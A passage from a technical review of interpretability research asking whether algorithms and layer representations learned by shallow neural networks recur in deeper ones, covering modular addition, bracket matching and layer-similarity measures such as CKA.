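3. The logit of each possible answer is the cosine of its angle from that point. The answer 1 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.866, and the rest get less.

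Step 2 requires the network to multiply one input by another. Attention can do this, because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that may depend on a different token. The Pizza algorithm doesn't need this multiplication:

1. The network places 10 and 3 on the circle as before.
2. It averages the two points, which gives (0.25, 0.067). This midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees.
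3. It doubles the angle to 30 degrees. Absolute values are enough to do this approximately, and an MLP block can compute them because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
4. It compares the result with each answer as the Clock does, but every logit is smaller in proportion to the midpoint's distance from the centre, here 0.259. The answer 1 gets 0.259 and its neighbours get 0.224.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre and every answer gets a logit of zero. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak signals.

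Using several circles compensates for this, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network with p = 59 down to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right. Adding three more, which work best for the pairs that the first three handle badly, brought it to 100 per cent.

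*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the MLP block doubles the angle. Each neuron applies ReLU to a cosine with its own offset, and its output weights have twice that offset. The sum of the outputs over many neurons approximates an integral proportional to the cosine the network needs. The same explanation held in another 150 transformers.

### Attention, width and depth

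Zhong and colleagues could push a one-layer transformer towards either algorithm with a setting they call the attention rate, α:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Most networks with circular embeddings learned the Clock at high values of α and the Pizza at low values. The switch happened at a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight is a single number at any width.

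Zhong and colleagues also trained deeper transformers, in which the circle was rarer. About 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 10, 12 and 6 per cent of those with two, three and four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, which they did not analyze in detail. The comparison is imperfect, because the one-layer networks varied in width while the deeper ones did not. The test for circularity was also strict, and a network could fail it while still using Fourier features in some form. But a researcher who had worked out the Clock in a one-layer transformer and looked for the same clean circle in a four-layer one would usually not have found it.

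### One family of algorithms, many choices of feature

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. A group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a polygon or the ways to reorder five objects. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine two elements from each of seven groups and proposed a single algorithm for all of them. It relies on representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements:

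1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The MLP block multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. The logit of each answer c is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), meaning the sum of the entries on its diagonal. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The trace for an answer c is twice the cosine of the angle between c and the correct sum, so the traces are twice the Clock's logits.

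Every MLP and transformer that Chughtai and colleagues examined fitted this description. However, a group has several basic representations, and the networks differed in which they used. In 50 runs on reorderings of five objects, most networks used two, commonly a four-dimensional one and one that records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Others used different combinations, and some used more than two. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, even though they had more parameters.

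Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the weak form of the universality hypothesis holds here and the strong form does not. Their networks all had one hidden layer, so the result is not direct evidence about depth. But even two shallow networks trained from different random seeds often use different sets of representations, which is a discouraging baseline for comparisons across depths.

Even the shared algorithm is in dispute. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found circuits that sort the reorderings into equal-sized blocks called cosets. One coset might contain all the reorderings that move the first object to third place. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, take these results to refute the claim of a shared algorithm.

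### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues tried to unify these accounts for modular addition and tested their proposal on networks of several depths. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. To find 11 + 8 with p = 15, one can work separately with remainders after division by 3 and by 5. The sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. It leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5, so the answer must also be 4, 9 or 14. Each list is a coset, and the answer is their intersection, 4.

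This works only if p has suitable factors, and 59 is prime. But a neuron that computes a cosine can do something similar. If p = 66, the output of a neuron with frequency 11 depends only on the input's remainder after division by 6, so it is the same at 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on, which form an exact coset. If p = 67, the outputs at those four numbers are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. The numbers are no longer equivalent, but the output changes only slightly from one to the next. McCracken and colleagues call such a series of numbers an approximate coset. It consists of a number c and the numbers reached from it by repeated steps of size d, where d is the step that moves the cosine as little as possible.

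In their model of a "simple neuron", the input is the sum of one cosine that depends on a and one that depends on b, both with frequency f. Together, the neurons with that frequency add cos(2πf(c − a − b)/p) to the logit of each answer c. The correct answer gets 1 from every frequency. A wrong answer may get nearly 1 from one frequency but usually gets much less from another. In the example with p = 67, an answer that is too large by 6 gets 0.996 from frequency 11 but −0.947 from frequency 5, for a total of about 0.05, while the correct answer gets 2. Adding these contributions does approximately what intersecting the lists does in the theorem, so McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

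They also proved that a network needs few frequencies. If it picks m of them at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct logit will exceed every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for p = 59 and eight for p = 5,900. The number required grows no faster than in proportion to log p. McCracken and colleagues predicted that networks with more than one hidden layer, or with trainable embeddings, would learn about this many. When they trained networks across a wide range of p, a logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies the networks learned.

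To test whether this description holds at different depths, the researchers fitted sine waves to the neurons of MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, then ran the networks with the fitted curves in place of the neurons. In most settings this did not reduce accuracy. The effect of depth depended on which property they examined.

| Property | What McCracken and colleagues found |
|---|---|
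| First-layer neurons | Close to simple neurons at all depths, in MLPs and transformers |
| Later layers of MLPs | Sums of the same kinds of wave |
| Later layers of transformers | Also waves that depend directly on a + b, which simple neurons do not contain |
| Number of frequencies in MLPs without trainable embeddings | About p/2 with one hidden layer, far fewer with more |

In the last row, depth has a large effect. These MLPs receive each number as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the number. With one hidden layer, they learn every available frequency (29 for p = 59). With a second hidden layer, they learn only a few, so most of the shallow network's features do not recur. Adding a trainable embedding instead has the same effect, although the embedding could itself be counted as an extra layer. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the number of frequencies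 drops. Using every frequency gives the widest possible gap between right and wrong answers, and their theorem shows only that a network can solve the task with fewer.

### A discovery or a coarser description?

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring graphs, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same abstract algorithm.

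A sceptic could object that any two programs for the same task are "the same" if described vaguely enough. This objection has some force because the definition of an approximate coset allows a series of any length short of the full set of numbers, so the claim that neurons respond to approximate cosets excludes very little by itself. The claim that neurons are single-frequency waves and the predicted logarithmic growth exclude much more, and both could have failed the tests on deeper networks. McCracken and colleagues also found that when p = 66, networks favour frequencies that produce exact cosets, as one would expect if the networks were doing something like the original theorem.

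Members of the same group later argued that the Clock and Pizza networks share more than an abstract method. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) plotted the joint inputs to all first-layer neurons with a given frequency, for every pair of numbers. Networks of both types produced the same filled disc, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. So did an MLP that adds the two embeddings, but an MLP that places them side by side produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

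They repeated this for networks with one, two and three layers, training 100 networks at each depth, and identified the shapes by counting holes. The first-layer shape was mostly the same at every depth, and in later layers it tended to become a circle. In this experiment, the first layer's shape depended more on how the network combines its two inputs than on how many layers followed. This is good evidence of representational recurrence in the first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the disc and the torus as one universal shape, because flattening the torus in a certain way yields the disc, but this again makes the description coarser.

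Treating the Clock and the Pizza as one algorithmic template leaves out differences in their behavior. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each type of network to a single circle, the Pizza network failed completely at certain differences between a and b, whereas the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Someone who knew only the shared template could not have predicted which sums would fail. The template is useful for deciding what kind of feature to look for in a deeper network, but it is too coarse to predict the effect of editing that network.

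### Tasks that give extra layers something to do

A single hidden layer is enough to add two numbers, so depth offers little advantage for that task. Depth can help more with longer calculations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies networks that combine k group elements in order. Two-layer networks can do this, but the number of neurons they need grows exponentially with k. A deeper network could combine neighbouring elements first and then combine the results, because (a + b) + (c + d) gives the same total as adding from left to right. The paper shows that this more efficient solution exists, but not that training finds it in deep networks.

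In another task, deeper networks did learn a new algorithm. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a series of examples that all follow the same hidden rule, in which z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. The input includes x, y and z for each example, but never a and b, and the model must predict z for a new x and y. The interesting test is out-of-distribution generalisation, which here means following rules, or pairs (a, b), that never occurred in training.

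In one task, a transformer must infer a hidden rule from examples, such as z = 2x + 3y from (1, 2) → 8 and (3, 1) → 9. The smallest transformer that could do this had two layers, which is also the usual minimum for induction heads. He et al. identified two methods for inferring the rule.

- Ratio Matching looks for an example that is a multiple of the new input. The input (3, 6) is three times (1, 2), so the answer is 3 × 8 = 24.
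- Modular Regression combines several examples. The input (4, 3) is not a multiple of either example, but it is their sum, so the answer is 8 + 9 = 17.

Modular Regression can, in principle, answer any question from two examples that are not multiples of each other. Ratio Matching needs an example with the right ratio of y to x. There are 30 possible ratios, so even 31 random examples would cover only about 65 per cent of them on average.

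Two-layer models used Ratio Matching regardless of the number of examples in the prompt. Four-layer models also used it with one or two examples, but switched to Modular Regression as the number grew, and their answers were nearly perfect with around ten. The shallow models' algorithm therefore recurs in the deeper models, but only until the prompt contains enough information for a better one. An experiment with only short prompts would have found the same algorithm at both depths.

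Some intermediate features also recur, but in different layers. Inputs with the same ratio of y to x have similar activations in the first layer of the two-layer model and the third layer of the four-layer model. He et al. attribute the two-layer model's failure to combine examples to its limited capacity. All their models had the same width, so the deeper ones also had more parameters, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of depth and parameter count.

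Adding layers can also make a solution less stable. When He and colleagues trained a six-layer model on 256 rules, it learned to handle new rules but lost the ability later in training, apparently because memorisation replaced it. They did not see this in models with two or four layers. Comparing only the fully trained networks would therefore have missed a solution that the six-layer model had learned earlier.

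### Matching brackets

Some tasks have such an obvious algorithm that researchers expect to find it in networks of any depth. One example is predicting the next closing bracket in a string such as "( [ ] {". A programmer would use a stack, a list that gains an entry with each opening bracket and loses its last entry with each closing one. At the end of this string, the last entry is "{", so the next closing bracket must be "}". A transformer could imitate this by attending to the most recent bracket that is still open.

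Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings with two types of bracket. All were at least 97 per cent accurate, but their attention patterns usually looked nothing like a stack and varied greatly between random initialisations. On one test string, the average difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

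Wen and colleagues proved that many different attention patterns can solve the bracket-matching task. In their simplified two-layer model, the first layer records each bracket's type and nesting depth. The main requirement for the second layer is that the contributions of matching brackets cancel out. In "( [ ] {", "[" and "]" cancel, which leaves "(" at depth one and "{" at depth two. The rest of the network can then identify the deepest open bracket. This works even if the second layer attends equally to every token, in which case its attention pattern contains no information about the algorithm.

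Other two-layer transformers do learn the stack-like pattern. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used at least 20 types of bracket. In their main models, at least 98 per cent of a closing bracket's second-layer attention went to its matching opening bracket. In harder versions of the task, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one. The studies differ in the number of bracket types, how the models represent position and other details, and neither isolates the cause of the different results. If attention patterns can differ this much among two-layer networks, a different pattern in a deeper network is weak evidence that depth has changed the algorithm.

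Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did vary depth in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers to classify strings of a single bracket type as valid or invalid. They chose the training strings so that checking whether the brackets nest properly gave the same answers as checking whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings of this kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but do not nest properly.

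No one-layer model followed the nesting rule. Most counted brackets, and a few trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used only the first bracket. Models with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting, depending on the random seed and training settings, but two-layer models followed the nesting rule more often than three-layer models. Weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting and three-layer models more likely to count. On strings like those in training, a researcher would have found behavioural recurrence at all three depths, even though many of the deeper networks had learned a different rule from the one-layer models.

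## Do the layers of a deep model line up with those of a shallower one?

For models trained on photographs or ordinary text, researchers often compare whole layers instead of algorithms. If one network has 12 layers and another has 48, layer 6 of the smaller network might correspond to layer 6 of the larger one, to layer 24, or to no layer at all. A match with layer 6 would suggest that the deeper network repeats the shallow computation and then computes something new. Layer 24 is at the same relative depth, meaning the same fraction of the way through the network, so a match there would suggest that the deeper network does much the same computation in more steps. The idea that deep networks work this way is called the stretching hypothesis.

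### What the measures ignore

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) became a standard measure after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that it could identify corresponding layers. A researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and records the activations of the two layers as matrices X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average, the score is

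CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It reaches 1 only if one layer's arrangement of the inputs is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other's.

A simpler approach is to fit a linear map f that predicts the deep layer's activations from the shallow layer's, and measure what it misses:

error = ‖deep activations − f(shallow activations)‖ ÷ ‖deep activations‖

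The two measures can rank the same pairs of layers differently. An example uses four sentences: a formal one in English about weather, an informal one in English about sport, an informal one in French about weather and a formal one in French about sport. If we code language, topic and formality as +1 or −1, no two of these properties are correlated across the four sentences. Layer P stores language and topic at equal strength. Layer Q also stores language and topic, but language three times as strongly as topic. Layer R stores language and formality, with language again three times as strong.

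For P and Q, the diagonal entries are 12 and 4 in YᵀX, 4 and 4 in XᵀX, and 36 and 4 in YᵀY. The CKA is (12² + 4²) ÷ (√32 × √1,312), or about 0.78.

| Comparison | Shared features | CKA | Error of the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | Language and topic | 0.78 | 0 |
| Q to R | Language only | 0.99 | 0.32 |

CKA gives the higher score to the pair that shares only one feature, because the strongest feature dominates the score. The linear map's error doesn't depend on how strongly the shallow layer represents a feature, so the map predicts Q from P perfectly. But the error can be small even when a feature is missing. If Q and R each stored language at ten times the strength of its other feature, the error would be only 0.1, although R would still contain a feature that Q lacks.

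A linear map also has to be fitted on many more inputs than the layer has dimensions, or it can fit almost anything. Kornblith and colleagues took ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and tried to find each layer's counterpart in another network by choosing the most similar layer. They chose correctly 99.3 per cent of the time with CKA and 45.4 per cent with linear regression. The difference was much smaller on transformers, where all the measures they tried did reasonably well.

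Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers freeze the early layers of one network, the sender, and the late layers of another, the receiver. They then train a small layer to join the two parts and compare the stitched network's accuracy with the receiver's. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, keep the joining layer simple because a more powerful one could make up for a useless sender. They found that with full fine-tuning, the test can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

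*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts training the joining layer to minimise error on the task with training it to reproduce the receiver's usual activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that the second method is a least-squares problem when the layer is linear, so it is much like fitting the linear map above.

Success on the task is weaker evidence that two layers correspond. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small residual networks could reach high accuracy when the sender's layer came from a later stage than the receiver's, even if the two layers were far apart. They suspect that the joining layer produces unusual activations that happen to give the right answers. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) similarly notes that the joining layer needs to produce only a few activations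 that are sufficient for each behaviour. For a ten-class classifier, ten vectors might be enough. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) therefore argues for testing compatibility in both directions, and cites networks that can be stitched together even though they rely on different visual cues.

These measures provide evidence, at most, that a shallow network's representations recur in a deeper one. They don't show which individual features match or test whether two layers compute their activations in the same way.

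### Image classifiers and the dominant direction

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare image classifiers of different depths trained on CIFAR-10. Corresponding layers came in the same order, and the deeper network's additional layers appeared to be "inserted in between the old layers". We would expect this pattern if the deeper network stretched the shallower one's processing over more layers. It may also be relevant to growing a trained network by adding layers.

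Extra layers were not always useful. Doubling the depth of a convolutional network without skip connections improved its accuracy, but making it four or eight times as deep reduced accuracy. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

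*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) compared residual networks with 32 to 164 layers, along with shallower but wider ones. Across architectures, similar layers tended to be at the same relative depth, but only in networks without "block structure", a long run of layers with similar representations, as measured by CKA. Block structure appears when a network is large relative to its training data, and smaller networks also develop it when trained on less data.

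Block structure comes from a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the activations and passes almost unchanged from layer to layer. Removing that direction nearly eliminated the block from the CKA scores. Similarly, language dominated the comparison between Q and R.

The block also differs between very deep networks that have the same architecture but different random seeds. A mismatch between the block and a shallow network's layers is therefore not necessarily due to the difference in depth. Nguyen and colleagues could delete layers from the block with little loss of accuracy, so at least some of these layers were redundant for the task.

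Networks with matching layers can still behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 networks with 62 layers and 100 with 14 layers that were twice as wide. The two groups had the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their accuracy on individual images differed by more than chance would explain.

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary networks with recurrent ones, which apply the same block of layers several times. On CIFAR-10, a recurrent network with 12 million parameters performed almost exactly as well as an ordinary 15-layer network with 31 million. Images generated to activate units at each depth also showed the same kinds of features in both networks. A progression from simple to complex features therefore doesn't require each layer to have its own weights.

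Even if a deep network only repeats what a shallow one does, it may solve problems that the shallow one can't. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks with 8 to 44 layers to solve mazes. Deeper networks generally did better, whether or not they reused their weights, and larger mazes were harder at every depth.

### From Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 14B

The main evidence for stretching in language models comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). They compared two independently trained models with the same tokenizer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger one's.

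Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if the deep model performed new computations, the shallow model's activations should predict those computations poorly, and only about as many deep layers should be predictable as the shallow model has. Instead, the prediction error was lowest between layers at the same relative depth. Layer 14 of the shallow model, for instance, would correspond to about layer 24 of the deep one. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but the pattern was clear. They concluded that the deep model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the shallow one than one that does entirely new computations.

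The larger model is wider as well as deeper, and it has more than three times as many attention heads per layer. Qwen 2.5 7B would be a useful control because it has 28 layers, like the 1.5B model. A map between those two would show how much error arises when depth is the same but width and training differ.

Csordás and colleagues also looked at how individual models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, use their layers. Around the middle of the network, the layers' outputs become much smaller relative to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half affects the prediction at the current token but has little effect on how the model processes later ones. They infer that the second half mostly refines the current prediction. They did not find that models rely on later layers for harder mathematics problems or questions that require more steps. But when they trained smaller models from scratch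 on mathematics, those models used more depth for later steps of a calculation.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this analysis to four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They defined effective depth as the point where a model seems to switch from computing to refining, and located it in three ways:

- where layers begin to strengthen what is already in the stream instead of erasing it
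- where the distance between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum
- where the five likeliest tokens at an intermediate layer first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

The table gives each point as a fraction of the model's layers, for the instruction-tuned models on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Layers | Strengthening begins | Distance halves | Top tokens overlap |
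|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The fractions change little with depth, as stretching predicts. If the 64-layer model first repeated the 28-layer model's computation and then added something else, it would probably have reached these points at different fractions. But the three definitions give different answers for how much of the network is effective, and by the last one nearly all of it is. They can also be unstable. For a version of the 1.5B model trained on another model's reasoning, the distance between predictions gave an effective depth of 0.07, while token overlap gave 0.86. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics need improvement.

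*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models on chains of relations and found that they used more layers to combine information from different tokens as the chains grew longer. This conflicts with the finding that models use the same depth for easy and hard problems. Among GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, the effect was strongest when training did not also have to preserve general language ability. Difficulty is easier to control in this task than in mathematics problems, where a harder question may need different knowledge as well as more steps.

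### Smaller steps or repeated attempts?

"Stretching" could describe more than one mechanism. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three accounts of what additional layers do:

- In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those below it. Networks of different depths should then match at the same layer number, with new features in the additional layers.
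- In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path from input to output, and a deeper network takes smaller steps along it.
- In ensemble averaging, many layers each attempt a similar transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia models, the first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees regardless of the model's depth, but the middle layers turn it by an angle that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to depth. In Pythia-410M, 99.6 per cent of tokens received fairly even updates throughout the middle layers. The other 0.4 per cent hardly changed there, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. The even updates are evidence against compositional assembly in most layers. Successive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which makes a smooth path unlikely.

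The accounts also predict different effects on loss. If each of ℓ layers makes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the errors partly cancel and total about √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/ℓ. If a fully trained network instead follows a smooth path, this part should fall as 1/ℓ³, so doubling the depth would cut it to an eighth rather than a half.

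Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent by fitting about 200 results from Chinchilla, an earlier study of how loss depends on model size and data, with separate terms for width, depth and data. The exponent for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the value for ensemble averaging. They found similar behaviour in small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network with unrelated weights in each layer. When the 128-layer network used the same weights in every layer, which produces a smooth path, the exponent approached 3 with enough training but could stay near 1 when training was incomplete. An exponent of 1 therefore isn't enough to identify the mechanism, and Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out others.

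The mechanism affects how a shallow network's features would appear in a deep one. If the deep network takes smaller steps, several layers may together compute what one shallow layer computes, and no single layer will contain the whole feature. If it averages repeated estimates, many layers may each contain a rough version of the feature, and ablating one of them may have little effect.

Liu and colleagues also allow for a mixture, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging takes place within each group. They traced how Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" and found an earlier group of layers that retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later group that extracts the city. If both groups grow in proportion to the network's depth, layers at the same relative depth will match. The diagonal that Csordás and colleagues found is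 therefore compatible with computation in distinct stages, as long as the number of stages stays the same.

### A minimum number of steps

In a synthetic language, researchers can calculate how many stages a computation needs. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences generated from a tree. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on, producing 16 tokens after four levels.

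Belief propagation is the best algorithm for predicting the next token. It works up the tree, using the tokens so far to estimate the hidden symbols above them, and then works down to the next token. For a tree with L levels, it takes L − 1 steps up and L steps down, so a four-level tree takes seven steps. Doshi and colleagues constructed a theoretical network with one layer per step and compared it with trained eight-layer transformers.

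Doshi and colleagues compared the networks using pairs of languages that share the upper levels of the tree but differ in the lower ones, so that a sentence in one language has a translation in the other. In both the theoretical and the trained networks, the representations of a sentence and its translation were most alike in the middle layers, which encode the shared levels. They report that their conclusions hold for any transformer with at least seven layers, and that additional layers stretch the pattern over the network's depth.

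This suggests that a deep network may stretch a shallow one's computation if the shallow one already has enough layers for every step, but that below that threshold more depth allows new steps. The transformers that needed four layers to learn Modular Regression are an example of new computation, although they also had more parameters. The threshold is not always sharp. A shortcut solves the tree task in L + 1 steps, and some trained transformers appeared to use it, depending on their training data. Doshi and colleagues expect the full algorithm to be the usual one for natural languages.

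Their result concerns one summary of each layer, the similarity of translations, rather than a direct match between networks of different depth. The threshold for ordinary text is also unknown. A 28-layer model might have enough layers for most next-token predictions but not the hardest ones. An average over many tokens would then show stretching even if the deeper model did something new on a few of them.

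### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place, neighbouring layers look alike even if they do completely different things. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how large this effect is. They define effective depth differently from Hu and colleagues, as an estimate of how many distinguishable states the stream passes through:

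D = L ÷ (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

Here L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers that are k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D equals L if all layers are unrelated and 1 if every pair of layers has a CKA of 1.

Now suppose every layer adds an update of the same size that has nothing in common with any other. Under Gahtan and colleagues' assumptions, the CKA between layer l and a later layer m is l/m. Layers 30 and 31 therefore have a CKA of 0.97, even though layer 31's update is entirely new. The formula for D reduces to 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for a 32-layer network and always less than 2.

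A low D is therefore no evidence that a network's layers are wasted. Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 language models, and 15 fell below this reference value, by 20 to 44 per cent. They trace most of the gap to correlations between the layers' updates, and warn against treating it as evidence of unused depth. CKA also ignores rotations, so it would miss a layer that only rotated the whole stream.

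Gradual change also weakens the evidence from the diagonal. Two language models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same next tokens, whatever their depths. If both streams move gradually from one to the other, a layer a quarter of the way through each model will tend to contain much information about the current token and little about the prediction, and this balance will tend to be reversed near the end. Linear maps could then work best between layers at equal relative depth even if the two models computed their predictions differently.

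### Calibrating the scores

The height of a similarity score is even less reliable than its location. As Gröger and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the CKA between two unrelated layers rises with the ratio of their width to the number of inputs. To correct for this and for the bias from searching many layers, they set a threshold that only 5 per cent of the scores from shuffled inputs exceed, and rescale:

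calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (maximum score − threshold)

If the observed CKA is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.6, the calibrated score is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. Anything below the threshold counts as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Similarity measured by linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on whether the same inputs are nearest neighbours in both models. So larger models may increasingly place the same inputs close together without arranging the inputs the same way overall.

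These corrections matter most for claims that one pair of models is more alike than another, and less for the diagonal in the Qwen comparison, which depends on where the best match lies within a single pair of models. Within each model, every layer has the same width, so the width bias should be similar for all pairs of layers and shouldn't favour layers at equal relative depth.

### Computation that layers produce only together

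If every layer in a deep model made its contribution independently, the model would be a collection of shallow computations. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure how far this is from the truth. For two layers, they run both, each one alone and neither, and combine the results:

joint part = (both) − (earlier layer only) − (later layer only) + (neither)

In the one-number network with a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0.2 and an input of 1, this is 1.8 − 1.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.1, which equals the contribution of the path through both layers. Unlike path expansion, the definition also works for nonlinear layers. It extends to larger groups by subtracting the contributions of all smaller groups. Kim and Lim divide the size of the joint part by the size of the last layer's update, which here gives 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.33. The ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a share of the update.

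They applied this to groups of two to six adjacent layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. In Pythia-410M, the ratio for pairs rose from 0.35 at the start of training to 0.62 at the last checkpoint they used. For groups of six it rose from 0.02 to 0.98. The ratio increased in all 35 combinations of model and group size.

Kim and Lim then deleted the joint part from the residual stream as the model ran. In all 35 cases, this harmed the model's predictions more than deleting a random vector of the same size. Layers in trained models therefore depend on one another, which counts against a strict version of ensemble averaging. The finding fits better with averaging inside groups that have different functions, and it is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers depend little on one another only in the second half of the network. In Pythia-410M, the joint computation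 became concentrated in a band of fairly early layers.

Pairs of layers with more similar activations tended to have a smaller joint part, so similarity gives some information about redundancy. But the two measures sometimes identified different layers for removal, especially in Amber.

These results don't show that deeper models perform computations that shallower ones lack. The ratio for groups of six showed no clear trend with depth. It was 1.38 in the 16-layer Pythia-1B, 0.81 in the 32-layer Pythia-2.8B and 1.40 in the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B. A deep model could also spread a shallow model's computation over layers that depend heavily on one another.

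### How to tell stretching from new computation

The location of the best match can't settle the question, because a deep model might stretch out most of a shallow model's computation and also add something new in directions that contribute little to CKA or prediction error. Researchers could learn more by removing the part of the deep model's residual stream that no shallow layer predicts and seeing what the model can no longer do, using an equally large random vector as a control, as Kim and Lim did. If the deep model lost mainly the abilities that the shallow one lacks, that would be good evidence of new computation. The same test on two shallow models with different seeds would show how much damage to expect from differences unrelated to depth.

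One could test whether the diagonal reflects more than gradual change by subtracting from each layer's activations whatever a linear map can predict from the layer before. Doshi and colleagues did this in pretrained language models and found that the remainders for translated sentences were more similar across languages than the full activations were. If the remainder at each layer of a deep model also matched the remainder at the same relative depth in a shallow one, the case for stretching would be much stronger.

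The cleanest test would be to train networks of equal width but different depths on a task with a known minimum number of steps. In networks with fewer layers than that minimum, each additional layer should make available a new intermediate result that can't be predicted from the activations of any shallower network. In networks with more layers than the minimum, the same results should appear in the same order, spread over more layers.

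## Can individual features be matched between models of different depth?

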